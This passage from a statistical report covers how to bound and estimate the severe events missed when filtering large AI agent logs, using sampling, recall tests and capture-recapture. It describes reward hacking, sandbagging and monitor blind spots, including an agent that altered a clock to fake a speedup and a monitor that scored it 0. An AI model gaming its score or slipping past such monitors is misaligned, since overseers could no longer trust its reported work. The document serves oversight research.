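Here N_h is the number of records in stratum h and p_h is the share of the sampled records there that contain an event. This estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because people make the final judgement and every record has a known chance of selection. A poor classifier only makes the estimate less precise. If n_h is the number of records read in stratum h, the variance is

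Σ (N_h / N)² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

When readers cover a large part of a stratum, its variance term shrinks by a further factor of 1 − n_h/N_h. For a fixed total number of readings, the variance is lowest when n_h is proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)). Larger strata and those with higher event rates therefore get more readings.

Consider an invented discarded set of a million records with 100 events, and readers who can manage 10,000 records.

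| Score | Records | Events | Records to read | Weight of one find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 80 | 2,541 | 4 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 18 | 3,631 | 25 |
| Low | 900,000 | 2 | 3,828 | 235 |

Each sampled record's weight is the number of records it represents. With this allocation, the standard error of the estimated total is about 35 events. A simple random sample of 10,000 records would contain one event on average, and the standard error of its estimate would be 100 events, as large as the total itself.

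Reviewers do not know the event rates in advance, so they cannot calculate the best allocation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, approximate it with a small pilot sample from each stratum. They add one artificial positive and one artificial negative to each pilot, so that a stratum whose pilot contains no events is still allocated some readings. They study an EU law that requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, which they interpret as precision and recall.

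They tested the method on 1.7 million news comments with known labels. A filter with ten keywords caught 33% of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it left up were toxic. Estimating that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value required 2,247 labels with a simple random sample. About 940 were enough with eight strata based on a language model's scores, and 1,242 with a simpler word-based classifier instead. With the language model's scores, 353 would have been enough if the strata and allocation had been chosen by someone who already had all the labels.

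The savings were smaller on Reddit, where Wei and colleagues looked for personal attacks in six communities, using a classifier trained on a different community. Stratifying reduced the number of labels needed by between 15% and 42%. Assuming every removal was correct, moderators had removed at most 10% of the personal attacks in r/politics and at most 84% in r/legaladvice. But the intervals printed with these percentages look much too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the paper estimates that 1.5% of visible comments were attacks, with an interval of 1.25% to 1.75%. That estimate corresponds to six attacks among 400 labelled comments, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 3%.

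Harmful comments in both experiments were thousands of times more common than severe events are likely to be in an agent log. Halving the number of readings helps when 2,247 are needed, but halving 113 million still leaves more than 56 million, too many for the saving to help.

### An event with a low score

In the invented example, the low stratum contains two events. Readers review 3,828 records from it, and those records include at least one of the events less than 1% of the time. When they do, a single find adds 235 events to the estimate. Otherwise the low stratum adds nothing to the estimate or to its variance.

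Suppose the readers find 20 events in the high stratum, one in the middle and none in the low. The estimate is 104, close to the truth. The usual method, which adds 1.645 standard errors, gives an upper bound of about 154. But if the low stratum contained 700 events, the readers would still find none about 5% of the time, and would then report the same upper bound.

In *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023), researchers at the self-driving car company Waymo compare ways to avoid this error. Waymo's software flags possible driving incidents, and people review a sample of them in several rounds, sampling some groups of incidents at higher rates than others. The researchers simulated this process with an average of 11 true incidents and calculated intervals that should contain the true rate 90% of the time. When reviewers had sampled only a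 tenth of the flagged incidents in the first round, intervals from the worst standard method contained the true rate only about 60% of the time. Intervals based on the gamma distribution contained it 97% of the time, but were up to three times as wide as those from one of the standard methods. The gamma method was also the only reliable one across 100,000 further scenarios.

The gamma method calculates its upper limit as if there were one more event in the stratum with the largest weight. In the example with 21 finds, the limit is about 800 events instead of 154. If readers find nothing in any stratum, the limit at 95% confidence is 3.0 times the largest weight, which is the rule of three applied to the least-sampled stratum. The Waymo paper assumes that the software flags every incident, so its results give no information about discarded records. But the interval works for any stratified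 sample, including one drawn from discarded records.

When a sample contains no severe events, having sampled by score can make the guarantee worse. In the example, the gamma limit would be 3 × 235, or about 705 events, whereas a simple random sample of the same size with no severe events gives a limit of 300. The limit is higher because all the missed events could be in the stratum that reviewers sampled at the lowest rate. Unless reviewers assume otherwise, sampling every stratum at the same rate gives the lowest bound. To justify a lower figure, they need evidence that the classifier gives severe events high scores. Such evidence is hardest to get for unfamiliar kinds of events, which are also the ones a filter is most likely to have discarded.

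Sampling by score, starting with the highest scores, is still a good way to find out whether the filter missed any events. Readers should report events found this way separately if they did not choose the records at random.

### Does an elusion sample overstate recall?

Lawyers disagree about whether a sample of the discarded documents is enough to validate a search. In technology-assisted review (TAR), a classifier helps to select documents. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, favours elusion tests, which sample the discarded documents, when responsive documents are rare. It argues that a random sample of the whole collection would then contain too few responsive documents to be useful.

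ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* takes the opposite side. Its author, Douglas Forrest, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually want defendants to search harder. In his hypothetical example, a classifier selects one million of five million documents for human review, and nobody reads the other four million. The reviewers mark 250,000 documents as responsive and reject 750,000. Based on an elusion sample, an estimated 80,000 of the unread documents are responsive, so recall appears to be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Then someone checks samples of the reviewers' decisions and finds that only 225,000 of the documents marked responsive are correct, and that 300,000 of the rejected documents are responsive. Recall is then 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

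The size of this gap depends on Forrest's assumption that 40% of the rejected documents were responsive, which would mean the review was very bad. But he also cites two real comparisons. In a 2024 study by Grossman and four colleagues, elusion-based estimates of recall were sometimes 16 to 36 percentage points too high, for example 91% instead of 55%. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave reported a review in which an elusion sample contained no responsive documents, so the software calculated recall as 100%. An expert who judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions estimated recall at 64%. Forrest reports that courts have rejected plans that relied on an elusion sample alone in lawsuits against Uber and over insulin prices.

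Much of this dispute is about which documents count as discarded. In the hypothetical collection, the elusion sample covered only unread documents. The law firm Sidley describes an elusion test that also covers documents that reviewers read and rejected. Under that definition, Forrest's example has an estimated 380,000 missed documents and a recall of 40%, close to his corrected figure. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for a company that sells review software with an elusion test, recommend a random sample of the whole collection in most cases. So both sides accept that a sample of the unread documents measures only one of the steps at which a review can miss relevant documents.

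The same applies to a log review with several filters. A sample of what the text search dropped cannot reveal events that the search flagged and the model or the human readers then rejected. A sample of the whole log would include few records from these later steps, because the text search alone discarded 98% of Anthropic's transcripts. Sampling each step's discards separately is better. If a model rejected nearly all of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, a random sample of 3,000 rejects with no events in it would give an upper bound of about 9,200 missed events at that step, a fiftieth of the bound for the text search.

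### Acceptance tests

Some reviewers do not need an estimate of recall and only want to know whether it is high enough. One popular test is *accept on zero*, in which they pass the search if a random sample of the discarded set contains nothing responsive. Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, calculates how large the sample must be. The elusion rate E depends on prevalence ρ, recall R and precision P:

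E = ρ(1 − R) / (1 − ρR/P)

The denominator is the share of all documents that the search discarded, which is close to one when prevalence is low, so E is roughly ρ(1 − R). If reviewers pass a search only when a random sample of about 12/ρ discarded documents contains no responsive ones, a search with recall below 70% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) discusses a search in which about 0.13% of the documents were responsive. At that prevalence, the test would take around 9,500 documents. Estimating recall to within five percentage points takes about 400 randomly chosen responsive documents, and finding those would mean reading around 300,000 documents.

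The smaller sample has serious drawbacks. Its size depends on the prevalence, which reviewers rarely know when events are rare. The test also fails many good searches. In Dimm's calculation, a search with 90% recall passes only about 29% of the time, and a search needs recall above 94% to be more likely to pass than fail. Finally, judging a single borderline document not responsive can turn a failed test into a passed one, and readers who see almost nothing but irrelevant documents may be inclined to judge it that way.

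Dimm proposes a test in stages, based on a sample of the whole collection. Reviewers read random documents until they have found 25 responsive ones, and then count how many of these the search had also found. If the result is clear, they stop. If not, they continue to the next stage. These are the limits for a test that separates searches at a recall of 75%:

| Responsive documents in the sample | Reject if the search found at most | Accept if it found at least |
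|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 | 24 |
| 50 | 32 | 43 |
| 100 | 69 | 82 |
| 200 | 145 | 156 |
| 400 | 300 | 301 |

Dimm chose the limits so that the whole procedure has at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a search with recall below 70%, and at most a 2.5% chance of rejecting one with recall above 80%. If recall is actually 90%, reviewers need about 50 responsive documents on average. If it is 75%, the hardest case, they need 272, which is still fewer than 400.

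### Stopping rules

Reviewers can also wrongly accept a filter if they respond to each missed event by changing the filter and drawing a new sample, then stop at the first clean one. If each test has a 2.5% chance of passing an inadequate filter and the changes do nothing, the chance that at least one of ten tests passes it is 22%. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, call this sequential bias and find it in most of the rules that lawyers use to decide when to end a review.

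It also affects reviewers who use the same sample throughout. Suppose they want a recall of 50%, so they set aside 10 random responsive documents, work through the collection, and stop as soon as they have found 5 of the 10. Lewis and colleagues show that in a large collection the expected recall at that point is 1/2 × 10/11, or about 45%.

Their solution is to fix in advance how many of the sampled documents must turn up, and to set that number high enough for a guarantee. Suppose reviewers want to be 95% confident of a recall of at least 80%, and have a random sample of 14 responsive documents. As long as recall is below 80%, each of the 14 has a less than 80% chance of having turned up already. The chance that all 14 have done so is below 0.8^14, or 4.4%. Reviewers who wait for the last of the 14 therefore have their guarantee, however often they check along the way. In general, for a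 sample of r documents and a target recall t, the required number is the smallest j for which

Σ C(r, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 0.95, for k from 0 to j − 1

With a sample of 30 documents, the reviewers can stop after reaching 28 of them, and with a sample of 457, after reaching 380. A larger sample takes more work at the start but can save much more later, because waiting for the last sampled document may mean reading most of the collection. In one experiment, the most laborious of 100 trials with a sample of 14 took 14 times as much work as the most laborious one with a sample of 30.

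Log reviewers could use the rule to set a classifier's threshold, lowering it until the filter flags the required number of sampled events. If they may have to repeat an elusion test, they could more simply divide the permitted error between the tests in advance. With two tests at 97.5% confidence each, and a bound of 3.7/n instead of 3/n, the chance that either test gives a bound that is too low is at most 5%.

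Dimm's test needs at least 25 random positives, and the rule of Lewis and colleagues needs 14 for a recall of 80%. At one severe event per million records, people would have to read about 25 million records for the test or 14 million for the rule. The invented log, with 10 events in a million records, has too few for either. Reviewers cannot make up the shortfall with test positives they create themselves, because both guarantees require a random sample of the events actually in the log.

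## How can a filter's recall be measured when real events are few?

When a log has too few severe events for a random sample to find, reviewers can run the filter on records already known to contain such an event (test positives) and count how many it flags. The fraction flagged estimates the filter's recall, which is used in the earlier bounds on missed events.

### Where test positives come from

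Past incidents are the most realistic positives for testing a filter, and Anthropic checked that its 2026 search found its four known incidents again. But a company rarely has more than a handful, and someone has already found them, often with a similar search. Reviewers also tend to write their search terms and rubrics with these cases in mind. A filter may therefore find every known incident and still miss ones nobody has noticed, though missing a known incident clearly shows that it is inadequate.

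Labelled collections are sets of records that people have read and classified, often from many evaluations. They are larger, and they include harmless records, so reviewers can also use them to measure false alarms.

Reviewers can also plant events by adding records of them to the log before filtering starts. If the people who read the filtered records don't know which ones are planted, this tests both those people and the software. HackBench, a test set in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), is built in a similar way, but as a separate collection rather than part of a working log. It contains real transcripts of AI agents doing research, with both natural and synthetic examples of *reward hacking*, in which an agent games its score instead of doing the task. A language model has to list the commands that make up the hack, so it gets no credit for flagging the right transcript for the wrong reason.

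Simulated events are the easiest to produce in large numbers. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a collection of 517 generated transcripts of coding agents, 268 of which contain a reward hack. Three software engineers reviewed the transcripts and accepted about 81% of them. They rejected more of the hacks that are a matter of judgement, such as manipulating a program's runtime. The review made the collection more believable, but it may also have left too many easy cases.

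Researchers can also build tasks with a tempting shortcut and see which agents take it, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) did. The agents' behaviour is real even though the situation is artificial, but someone still has to decide which runs contain a hack. In this study two language models decided, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. People checked 31 cases, mostly difficult ones, and each model matched the human label in 19 of the 25 cases with clear verdicts. *BAITBENCH* notes that these cases were not a random sample, so 76% is not an estimate of the models' accuracy. The high agreement doesn't establish their recall either, since both models may miss the same hacks.

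*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide by researchers at the UK's AISI, its American counterpart and several other organisations. It recommends synthetic data when a category is rare. It also suggests running a broad scanner first and having people search the results for examples. This search finds real events, but only ones that the broad scanner can detect.

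### MALT, a labelled collection

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses language models as *monitors*, which read transcripts and score them for suspicious behaviour. In October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset for testing how well such monitors work. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on 403 software and research tasks. The labels cover behaviour that undermines an evaluation, mainly reward hacking and *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below one's ability). Most of this behaviour is much less serious than a break-in, but the transcripts resemble those in an agent log.

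| Group | Transcripts | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Natural examples of a labelled behaviour | 171 | Human review |
| Runs in which METR told the model to misbehave | 1,505 | Human review |
| Benign runs | 1,014 | Human review |
| Presumed benign runs | 8,229 | No individual check |

To find natural examples of reward hacking, METR looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and had models classify some transcripts. People then reviewed every candidate. This produced 103 examples. METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found none of the severe kinds, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage or refuse tasks. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, and METR used a second model to edit the mentions out.

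METR expects about 6% of the presumed benign labels, or about 490 transcripts, to be wrong. If all of these transcripts contain real misbehaviour, METR's searches found only about a quarter of the natural examples in the collection. The 171 it found may also be the easiest to detect, because they had odd scores or telltale words. METR tested its monitors only on reviewed transcripts, so its recall figures do not cover the rest.

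The monitors read each transcript in chunks and gave it a score from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could cope with false alarms on 5% of benign runs. At that false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. If the 87% is based on all 103 natural examples, that is about 90 catches, and recall could be as low as 81% at 95% confidence.

The monitor missed some obvious cases. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead altered the clock so that its program appeared a thousand times faster. The monitor scored this run 0, with the explanation that the agent had used valid optimisations and had not interfered with any timers. METR concludes that a strong result on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks, because the natural examples are few and the prompted ones are often obvious.

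### What recall do transcript scanners achieve?

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that includes both MALT and TRACE. It tested six language models on 5,021 responses and transcripts from six collections, and about half of these examples contained a reward hack. Each model estimated the probability of a hack, and an estimate of 50% or more counted as a flag. The model with the best overall ranking, Qwen 3.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean examples. Its published accuracy implies that it caught about 90% of the hacks.

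Recall varied widely between the collections in this average. For the four stronger models that covered all six, it was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE than on the other collections. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, that means recall of about 95% on the others and between 67% and 70% on these two. MALT and TRACE are the most relevant to agent logs because they are the two collections with agents that use tools over many steps. Quan and colleagues caution that they also differ from the others in length, type of task and method of labelling, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The test also excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments), including 153 of the 572 MALT transcripts in the benchmark. Recall could be different on very long runs, such as the ones behind Anthropic's incidents.

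*BenchShield* (2026), which describes a system that records what happens on the computers running an evaluation, reports a much worse result. In its test, a language model had to identify reward hacks from transcripts, without those records. By majority vote over three trials, the model missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The paper concludes that a transcript does not contain enough information for reliable detection. However, a model that was guessing would flag both groups equally often. This one flagged legitimate runs nearly twice as often as hacks, which suggests that it also applied different criteria from the paper's. The test was also small. The percentages fit a sample with 40 hacks, of which the model caught 14. The 95% interval for its recall would then be 21% to 52%.

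At the other extreme, Dubois and colleagues built a scanner for refusals, in which an agent declines to do its task. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed clear refusals, because models phrase them in many ways. A language-model scanner achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 on 400 transcripts, which requires a recall of at least 99.6%. But refusals are common and fairly easy to recognise. Since the figures range from 35% to over 99%, reviewers can't assume their filter has the same recall as another study's just because both use a language model. They have to test their own filter on the kind of event they are looking for.

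### How much can a small test set show?

The reasoning behind the rule of three also gives a lower bound on recall. A filter with recall r catches all of k independent test positives with probability r^k, which is at least 5% if

r ≥ 0.05^(1/k)

If a filter finds four out of four events, we can be 95% confident only that its recall is at least 47%. If it finds all k events in a larger sample, it could still miss up to about 3/k of all events at the same confidence level.

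To bound the events missed in a log, reviewers combine this limit with the result of the search. Either step can go wrong, so allowing a 2.5% error for each keeps the total within 5%. If the filter caught four out of four test events, its recall is at least 0.025^(1/4), or 40%. At that recall, the filter would miss all of seven events 2.9% of the time and all of eight events 1.7% of the time. Only the second figure is below 2.5%, so if the search found nothing, the upper bound on missed events is seven.

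| Test positives, all found | Recall at least | Most events missed if the search found none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 145 |
| 4 | 47% | 7 |
| 10 | 74% | 3 |
| 29 | 90% | 1 |
| 59 | 95% | 1 |
| 299 | 99% | 0 |

Testing a filter on ten known severe events gives a much better bound on its recall than testing it on four, but adding more events after that improves the bound slowly. To support the claim that a log contains no severe events when the filter finds none, the filter has to catch all of 146 test events.

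A filter with a true recall of 95% catches all 29 test positives only 23% of the time, so reviewers who require a perfect score would usually fail to show 90% recall, even though their filter exceeds that. They can allow for a few misses if they use more test positives.

| Recall to show at 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
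| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

With 61 test positives and two permitted misses, the same filter passes 41% of the time. Reviewers have to choose the column in advance. If they start with 29 positives, see a miss and extend the test to 46, they introduce the same sequential bias as lawyers who repeat an elusion test until it passes.

For measuring recall, only the number of positives matters, not the share of the log that people label. Dubois and colleagues labelled a quarter of their data, a share they took from MALT, and they list the right size of a validation set as an open question. In a log with four severe events, a random quarter would contain one of them on average.

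The test positives also have to be independent, because ten rewordings of the same break-in may amount to little more than one test. The calculation applies to real events only if the test positives resemble them.

### Intervals based on two samples

Lawyers usually estimate recall without test positives. They take one random sample of the flagged documents and another of the discarded ones, estimate the number of relevant documents in each set, and divide the estimate for the flagged set by the sum of the two estimates. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compared nine ways to calculate a confidence interval for this recall estimate.

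The simple normal approximation gives an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. As before, the standard error is zero if the discarded sample contains nothing relevant, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at 100% recall. The approximation also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, which is wrong when recall is high. One team in a 2009 legal search competition had an estimated recall of 78%, with an interval from 49% to an impossible 107%.

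Webber simulated many searches and counted how often each 95% interval contained the true recall. These are the averages for five of the methods:

| Method | Broad mix of searches | Legal searches | Small collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall as a simple proportion | 90% | 70% | 93% |
| Simple normal approximation | 94% | 86% | 93% |
| Normal, with one added to each count | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Koopman's ratio of two proportions | 95% | 95% | 97% |
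| Beta-binomial | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The simple proportion performs poorly here because it ignores the different sampling rates for flagged and discarded documents, a problem that does not arise with a single set of test positives. The normal approximation performs worst in legal searches, where relevant documents are rare in the discarded set and a sample often contains few or none.

Webber recommends the beta-binomial method. It starts from a weak prior for each set, equivalent to having seen half a relevant and half an irrelevant document, and updates it with the sample. A computer then draws a plausible number of relevant documents for each set and calculates the recall. It repeats this 40,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

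Even the best interval can't make up for a lack of events. In Webber's legal searches, 0.3% to 11.5% of all documents were relevant. In the earlier example, reviewers read 3,000 of Anthropic's discarded transcripts and find no events. The weak prior alone would put the expected number of missed events at about 79,000, so reviewers would learn more from test positives.

### Recall over several steps

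An event survives two filters in sequence only if both flag it. Reviewers might test each filter separately on the same 100 test positives and find that each catches 90. If both miss the same 10, the chain catches 90. If they miss different ones, it catches 80. In general, with recalls r₁ and r₂ on all events, the recall of the chain lies between

r₁ + r₂ − 1 and the smaller of r₁ and r₂

with a minimum of zero. Multiplying the two recalls gives 81% in this example, but that is correct only if the misses are unrelated. The range is much wider for weaker filters. With 60% each, the chain could catch anywhere from 20% to 60% of events.

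To get a single recall figure for two filters in a chain, reviewers have to measure the second filter's recall only on events that passed the first. If the first filter catches 60 of 100 test positives and the second catches 45 of those 60, the chain's recall is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%.

*hacktrace* (2026), a study of cheating by code-writing models, measured what its initial screen had left out. The screen sent a run to a language-model judge only if its code was long enough and it had either passed the visible tests or changed them. When the judge later read the skipped runs, it labelled 8,413 of them positive. The skipped runs could not include cheating that passed the tests, so the screen was suitable for counting successful cheating but not all attempts. Testing the judge on runs that passed the screen could not have revealed this limitation.

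A filter can also make the next step less accurate by passing on too little of a record. Quan and colleagues measured this effect with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean example. Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.977 when it read complete transcripts and 0.958 when it judged only excerpts it had selected itself. When a weaker model selected the excerpts, the AUROC fell to 0.879.

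If reviewers have enough test positives, they should run all of them through the whole chain, including the human readers. If 29 out of 29 test positives are found at the end, that supports an end-to-end recall of at least 90%. Three separate tests that each support at least 90% for one step would support only 73% for the chain, and with less confidence, because any of the three limits could be wrong. Separate tests are still useful for finding out which step loses events.

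### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers and language models can give each record a score, and reviewers choose the threshold score for flagging it. A lower threshold raises recall but gives people more to read. The following figures are for an invented log of one million records, read at 20 records an hour.

| Scores flagged | Recall | Harmless records flagged | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
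| 9 or more | 50% | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 7 or more | 70% | 10,000 | 500 hours |
| 5 or more | 87% | 50,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 3 or more | 95% | 200,000 | 10,000 hours |

If the log contains 10 severe events, lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 finds 0.8 more events on average and takes another 7,500 hours of reading. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the events are. The third row has the same recall and false-alarm rate as METR's best monitor for reward hacking. A 5% false-alarm rate was manageable for METR, but on Anthropic's 481 million transcripts it would produce about 24 million false alarms, which would take 600 working years to read.

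A lower threshold helps only if the missed events have middling scores. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. The run with the altered clock scored 0, so only a threshold that flagged every transcript would have caught it. Thresholds also don't carry over from one model to another. Quan and colleagues found that, at the same 50% threshold, the models they tested flagged between 2% and 35% of the clean examples.

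Reviewers should measure recall on cases they did not use to set the threshold. If they have 10 test positives and lower the threshold until it catches all 10, the measured recall will always be 100%. The expected recall on new events of the same kind is 10/11, or 91%. The lower bound of 74% still holds if the reviewers chose this rule in advance and adjusted nothing else, as with the stopping rule of Lewis and colleagues.

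In practice they usually adjust much more, including the model and its instructions. If they try 20 versions of a prompt on the same 10 test positives, and each version has a true recall of 70% with independent misses, the chance that at least one version finds all 10 is 44%. The reviewers would then pick that version and report a recall of at least 74%. They would therefore make a false claim 44% of the time, when the permitted rate is 5%.

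The guide by Dubois and colleagues gives a mild example of testing a scanner on data used to revise it. After scoring their refusal scanner on the validation set, they noticed that some agents had abandoned the task by claiming it was unsolvable. They added this behavior to the definition and ran the scanner on the same set again. Improving the definition was sensible, but an independent test would have needed a fresh set of transcripts.

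A filter can perform much worse on cases from a source it was not trained on. Quan and colleagues trained a small model to detect hacks and tested it on unseen examples from the same six collections, where its AUROC was 0.997. When they left one collection out of the training and tested the model on that collection, the average AUROC was 0.895. The two figures are calculated slightly differently, but a log reviewer is usually in the second situation, because a new log comes from models and tasks that the test set did not include.

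### A ceiling from misses that surface later

Some missed events come to light through a complaint, a report from a victim or a later investigation. They are a poor basis for estimating recall because nobody knows what share of misses surfaces, but each confirmed miss lowers the highest recall the review can have achieved. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), all at Meta, work this out for content moderation at online platforms in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a purely theoretical paper.

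If a review found T events and C distinct misses have since surfaced, then

recall ≤ T / (T + C)

Some of the later reports may be mistaken. If at most a share δ of them are, the ceiling becomes

recall ≤ T / (T + (1 − δ)C)

A review fails to meet a 95% recall target if the genuine misses discovered later exceed 5.3% (0.05/0.95) of the events it found. In one of the paper's examples, a platform removes a million posts and later confirms that it missed another 140,000. If all those misses are genuine, recall is at most 87.7%, even if every removal was correct. The platform could have met a 95% target only if at least 62% of the misses were confirmed by mistake.

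The ceiling is valid no matter how selective the reports are. If only the angriest users complain, C is smaller and the ceiling is higher than it could be. If no misses have surfaced, the ceiling is 100%, so a lack of reports is no evidence of good recall. Missing reports are likely to be common with AI agents, because the owner of a compromised server may never learn that an agent was responsible.

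T has to include every event found by any part of the review, or the ceiling will be too low. For example, if the ceiling is for the whole process, T includes any cases a security team removed from the log before the main search. When T is uncertain, reviewers need an upper limit for it, not a best estimate. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with 100 correct removals and five misses, where true recall is 95.2%. If precision is estimated at 95% in an audit, someone might use 95 for T and get a ceiling of 95%, which is below the true recall. Log reviewers can use the number of finds that people confirmed as T. If some of those are false alarms, the ceiling will be only slightly too high.

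The events found later must also come from the log that the review searched if they are to measure the filter's recall. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and a fourth was later found in transcripts that the search had left out. The first search therefore found at most 75% of the incidents, but that ceiling applies to coverage and recall combined. The filter itself may have caught every incident in the transcripts it was given.

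Reviewers can compare the ceiling with the recall they measured on test positives. If the filter had 90% recall in the tests, finding three events and missing a fourth in the review would be consistent with that result, because a filter with that recall misses at least one of four events 34% of the time. If the review found 30 events and 10 misses are known, the tests were probably too easy, because a filter with 90% recall would miss 10 or more of 40 events only about 0.5% of the time. There may also be misses that nobody has reported.

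## Can two filters together reveal what both missed?

Test positives may differ from the events in the log, and complaints reveal only some of the misses. Reviewers can also run a second filter on the same log and compare the events each one flags. If the second filter flags many events that the first missed, there are probably more that both missed.

*Capture-recapture* turns this comparison into an estimate. The method comes from ecology, where the biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen used it in 1896 to count plaice. A researcher catches some animals, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If a third of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably contained about a third of the population.

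### Estimating the total from the overlap

Suppose filter A finds 12 severe events, filter B finds 10, and 8 events are on both lists.

| | Found by B | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 8 | 4 |
| Missed by A | 2 | unknown |

Filter A found 8 of B's 10 events, which suggests a recall of 80%. B's finds serve as test positives for A, with the advantage that they are real events from this log. If A's 12 finds are 80% of all events, the log contains 15. In general, if A finds n₁ events, B finds n₂ and they share m, A's recall is about m/n₂, and the estimated total is

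N = n₁ / (m/n₂) = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the *Lincoln-Petersen* estimate. The filters found 14 different events between them, which leaves about one that both missed. The table gives the same result directly, as 4 × 2/8.

The formula fails if the filters share no finds, because it then divides by zero, and it is biased when the counts are small. Chapman's correction from 1951 addresses both problems:

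N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Its estimated variance is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

In the example, Chapman's estimate is 14.9 with a standard error of 1.2. The usual 95% interval runs from 12.6 to 17.2, so it includes totals below the 14 events reviewers have already found.

An exact upper bound is more useful. If the filters are independent and all events are equally easy to find, B's 10 finds are in effect a random draw from all N events. The overlap follows the hypergeometric distribution, like the finds in an elusion sample. The chance that 8 or more of B's finds are also on A's list is 5.6% if the log contains 21 events and 3.8% if it contains 22. The upper bound is therefore 21 events, including 7 that both filters missed.

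Complete agreement between the filters is also limited evidence that they found everything. If both find the same three events and nothing else, the estimate is that they missed none, but the log could contain five in total. If both find the same single event, it could contain 19. If neither finds anything, Chapman's formula gives zero however poor the filters are, and there is no upper bound on the number of events.

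### What the estimate assumes

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists four assumptions behind the simplest version of that method.

The population must be *closed*, meaning that no members join or leave between the two catches. For a log, both filters must search the same records. Otherwise, the comparison would confuse how well a filter finds events with how much of the log it searched. If one filter searched more records, reviewers should compare finds only in the records that both searched.

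Reviewers also have to match the two filters' finds correctly. If they failed to match two of the eight shared events, the overlap would fall to six and the estimate would rise from 15 to 20. Record numbers make matching easy unless an incident spans several runs. False alarms raised by only one filter also inflate the estimate, so reviewers need to check the finds. But if they wrongly dismiss a real event, it disappears from both lists, so the estimate covers only events that reviewers would recognise.

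The searches must be independent, meaning that an event A has found is no more likely to be found by B. Engineers lose this independence if they tune B on the events A found.

Finally, in at least one of the two searches, every event must have the same chance of being found. A random sample of the log would be an ideal second search because it meets this condition regardless of how the filter works, but it would rarely contain a severe event.

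Two filters alone cannot show whether they are independent. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the Lincoln-Petersen estimate from the *odds ratio*, a measure of how strongly two searches agree:

α = (found by both × missed by both) / (found only by A × found only by B)

Independence means that α = 1. Without that assumption, the number of events missed by both filters in the example is α × 4 × 2/8, which equals α. If α is 5, for instance, five events got past both filters. The three known counts don't determine α, so reviewers who use the method should report the result for several values of α.

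### Easy and hard events

Even filters that work independently on each event can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a log contains 20 easy events, which each filter finds with probability 0.9, and 20 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. On average, each filter finds 18 easy events and 2 hard ones. The number they share is

20 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.1² = 16.4

The estimated total is 20 × 20/16.4, or about 24, although there are 40 events. Since the filters found 23.6 different events on average, reviewers would conclude that they had missed about one, when they had missed about 16. Each filter would also appear to have a recall of 82% instead of its true 50%.

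The estimate is too low because an event that A found is probably easy to find, so B is likely to find it too. The odds ratio in this example is about 21.

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated this problem for two inspectors looking for 30 defects in software. In the following cases, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. The errors are medians over 1,000 simulated inspections, excluding those where the formula gave no estimate.

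| Defects | Error of Lincoln-Petersen | Error of Chapman | Inspections with no Lincoln-Petersen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | −3% | 0% | 0 |
| 20 easy, 10 hard | −30% | −27% | 0 |
| 10 easy, 20 hard | −57% | −53% | 2 |
| 30 hard | −77% | −73% | 808 |

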